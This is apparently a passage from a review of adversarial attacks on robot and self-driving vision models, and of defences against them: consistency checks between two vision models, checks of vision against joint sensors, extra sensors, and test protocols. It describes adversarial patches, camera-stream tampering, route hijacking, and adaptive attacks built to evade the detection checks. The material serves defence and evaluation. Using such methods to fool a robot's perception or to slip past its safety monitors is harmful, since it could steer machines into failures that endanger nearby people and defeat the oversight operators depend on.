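Chen and colleagues run an object detector and an instance segmentation model on the same picture and count the objects on which they agree. An object counts if the two boxes overlap by at least a set amount, such as an intersection over union of 0.5, and have the same label. If C₁ is the share of the detector's objects that match and C₂ is the share of the segmentation model's, the consistency score is

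C = 2 · C₁ · C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

Suppose the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and six match. Then C₁ is 0.6, C₂ is 0.75, and the score is 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

With the best pairs of models, the area under the ROC curve reached 99.9%, which means that a randomly chosen attacked picture has a lower score than a randomly chosen clean one 99.9% of the time. The result assumes that the attacker has the weights but aims the perturbation at only one of the two models. The best pairs had similar designs and backbones, which is surprising because a perturbation carries over most easily between such models. Chen and colleagues explain that the perturbation damages both models but in different ways, so the boxes and labels no longer match.

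Chen and colleagues then attacked both models at once while rewarding agreement between them. The average consistency score was 0.91 for clean pictures and 0.10 or less when they attacked only one model. Under the new attack it was 0.52, and both models still lost most of their accuracy, with mAP below 3. The area under the curve was 0.95, so the check still worked, but less well. The accuracy figures for this test match those of a pair of models with different backbones, so it apparently doesn't show how well the best pairs would hold up. They also say the attack could be improved, so a stronger version could lower the 0.95.

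A check with a high area under the curve can still raise many false alarms. If a robot checks 20 frames a second and wrongly flags one clean frame in a thousand, it will raise 72 false alarms an hour. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms but slow the robot's response.

Chen and colleagues also drove a test vehicle towards one printed adversarial stop sign. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the check raised an alert. The vehicle only recorded the alert, so the trial didn't test what a car should do next.

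#### Vision against the robot's joints

A robot arm has sensors in its joints, so it can calculate where its own body is without a camera. Wang and colleagues compare this position with the place where the vision encoder appears to find the robot. They noticed that many patches produce robot-like features at the position of the patch, as if a second arm had appeared there, while others suppress the features of the real arm. The check divides the picture into small regions and computes

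D = √( Σₖ πₖ · dₖ² )

πₖ is the share of the robot-like features found in region k, and dₖ is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the arm should be. D is zero if all of these features are in the right place, and about 32 pixels if 90% are in the right place and 10% are on a patch 100 pixels away. When D is too large, the system makes the encoder ignore the most suspicious regions and lets the robot continue.

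In the simulator, the average area under the curve was at least 0.95 for every attack on both OpenVLA and π0. Under attack, OpenVLA completed 10% or less of tasks without the defence and between 40% and 75% with it, depending on the attack and the set of tasks. The defence hardly changed its success on clean pictures. On a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with a patch and the defence. This is the best-controlled physical result among these robot studies, though with only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the patch and the defence runs from about 58% to 92%.

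Wang and colleagues tested attackers who know about the check. One attack tried to leave the robot's features unchanged, and another included D in its objective. In both cases, the patches that avoided disturbing the features or raising an alarm did little more harm than random noise. These tests adapted one existing attack and used only OpenVLA and one set of tasks, so a different attack might do more harm while still evading the check.

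As its designers acknowledge, the check would miss a patch that changes how the model perceives the duck but not how it perceives the arm, because that patch would not cause a mismatch. Such a patch might work on fewer tasks, but an attacker who knows a particular robot's routine needs it to work on only one of them.

#### More sensors

A second type of sensor can help because a pattern made for a camera usually doesn't affect the other sensor in the same way. A depth sensor, for example, would measure a printed picture of a cup as a flat sheet. But the benefit depends on how the robot combines its sensor data, and there is none if a camera-based model makes the decision alone.

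Some attacks already target systems with several sensors. Sun and colleagues cite one study in which physical changes caused consistent errors in camera and laser-scanner data, and another in which false laser signals matched the camera data closely enough to pass the system's checks. More sensors make an attack harder to carry out, but a designer can't assume that two sensors will never be wrong at the same time.

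Sun and colleagues' attack suggests an easier comparison, between the car's satellite position and its planned route. If the car drives straight on where it should have turned left, the two no longer match. They recommend comparing vision with maps, satellite positions and motion sensors over a longer period, but they did not test this. They tested a filter that smooths suspicious parts of the picture, which reduced successful hijackings only from 13 of 14 routes to 9, even though they had not changed the attack configuration. In four of the five failed hijackings, the car still followed at least 98% of the attacker's route.

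### Designing for each kind of access

If strangers can change only the scene, the robot's designer should worry more about visible objects than faint noise. A patch has to fill enough of the picture to work. With full access to OpenVLA, DURA had only a modest effect when the patch covered 1% of the picture or less, but caused failure in 77% of runs at 2% and 99% at 5%. A camera that sees less of the walls, screens and packaging that visitors can reach should therefore be safer. A second camera at a different angle might also help, since one patch would have to work in both views. Han and colleagues' real arm had only one camera, so there is no evidence from that experiment of how much a second would help.

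Limits on the number of queries help protect a model that a company runs on its own servers, but they do little for a robot on general sale, because an attacker can buy one and query it at home. If the robot's model is derived from a public one, the designer should assume that the attacker has the public model's weights.

The first defense against an attacker inside the camera stream is ordinary computer security, meaning encrypted connections and a way to confirm that each frame reaching the model came from the camera. In Sun and colleagues' physical test, the small car sent every frame over Wi-Fi to a server, which returned the steering command. If a commercial robot used a similar link, attackers could alter its images without touching the robot. Comparing two vision models offers limited protection because the attacker controls the picture that both receive. Comparing vision with joint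 readings is stronger, provided that the readings travel by a route the attacker hasn't reached.

Limits on speed, force and working area are useful against all these attackers if a separate controller enforces them without relying on the camera. They restrict the harm that a wrong movement can do, though they don't help the robot finish its task. Designers also have to decide what happens after an alarm. If every alarm stops the robot, anyone can stop it with a poster that triggers the alarm, which is the same result that Han and colleagues' patch achieved on the Franka arm. Stopping may be acceptable for a robot sorting parcels, but a car on a motorway needs a better response.

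### Testing a robot

Robots should be tested with patches from more than one surrogate model. Someone testing π0 only with Lu and colleagues' OpenVLA patch would have seen its success fall by 6 to 8.5 points, whereas VLA-Hijack patches optimized for π0 reduced its success on some tasks to about a tenth. The tests should include the public model on which the robot's model is based, other models with the same vision encoder, and at least one unrelated model. They should also include attacks computed with the robot's own weights, which the manufacturer has even if outsiders don't. The test report should give the worst result as well as the average.

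Testers should run whole tasks, because errors in single frames don't determine the outcome. They should match each test condition with a run that uses a harmless patch of the same size in the same place. They should also record different kinds of failure separately, since an arm that freezes and an arm that swings towards a person both count as failed runs in the LIBERO benchmark. If the robot has a defence, someone who knows exactly how the defence works but didn't design it should try to defeat it.

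Physical trials should vary the lighting, distance and patch position, and testers should run enough of them to support their claim. To show with 95% confidence that a patch causes failure less than 5% of the time, a tester needs about 59 runs without a failure. Lu and colleagues' three tasks and Wang and colleagues' 20 trials per condition both fall well short of that number.
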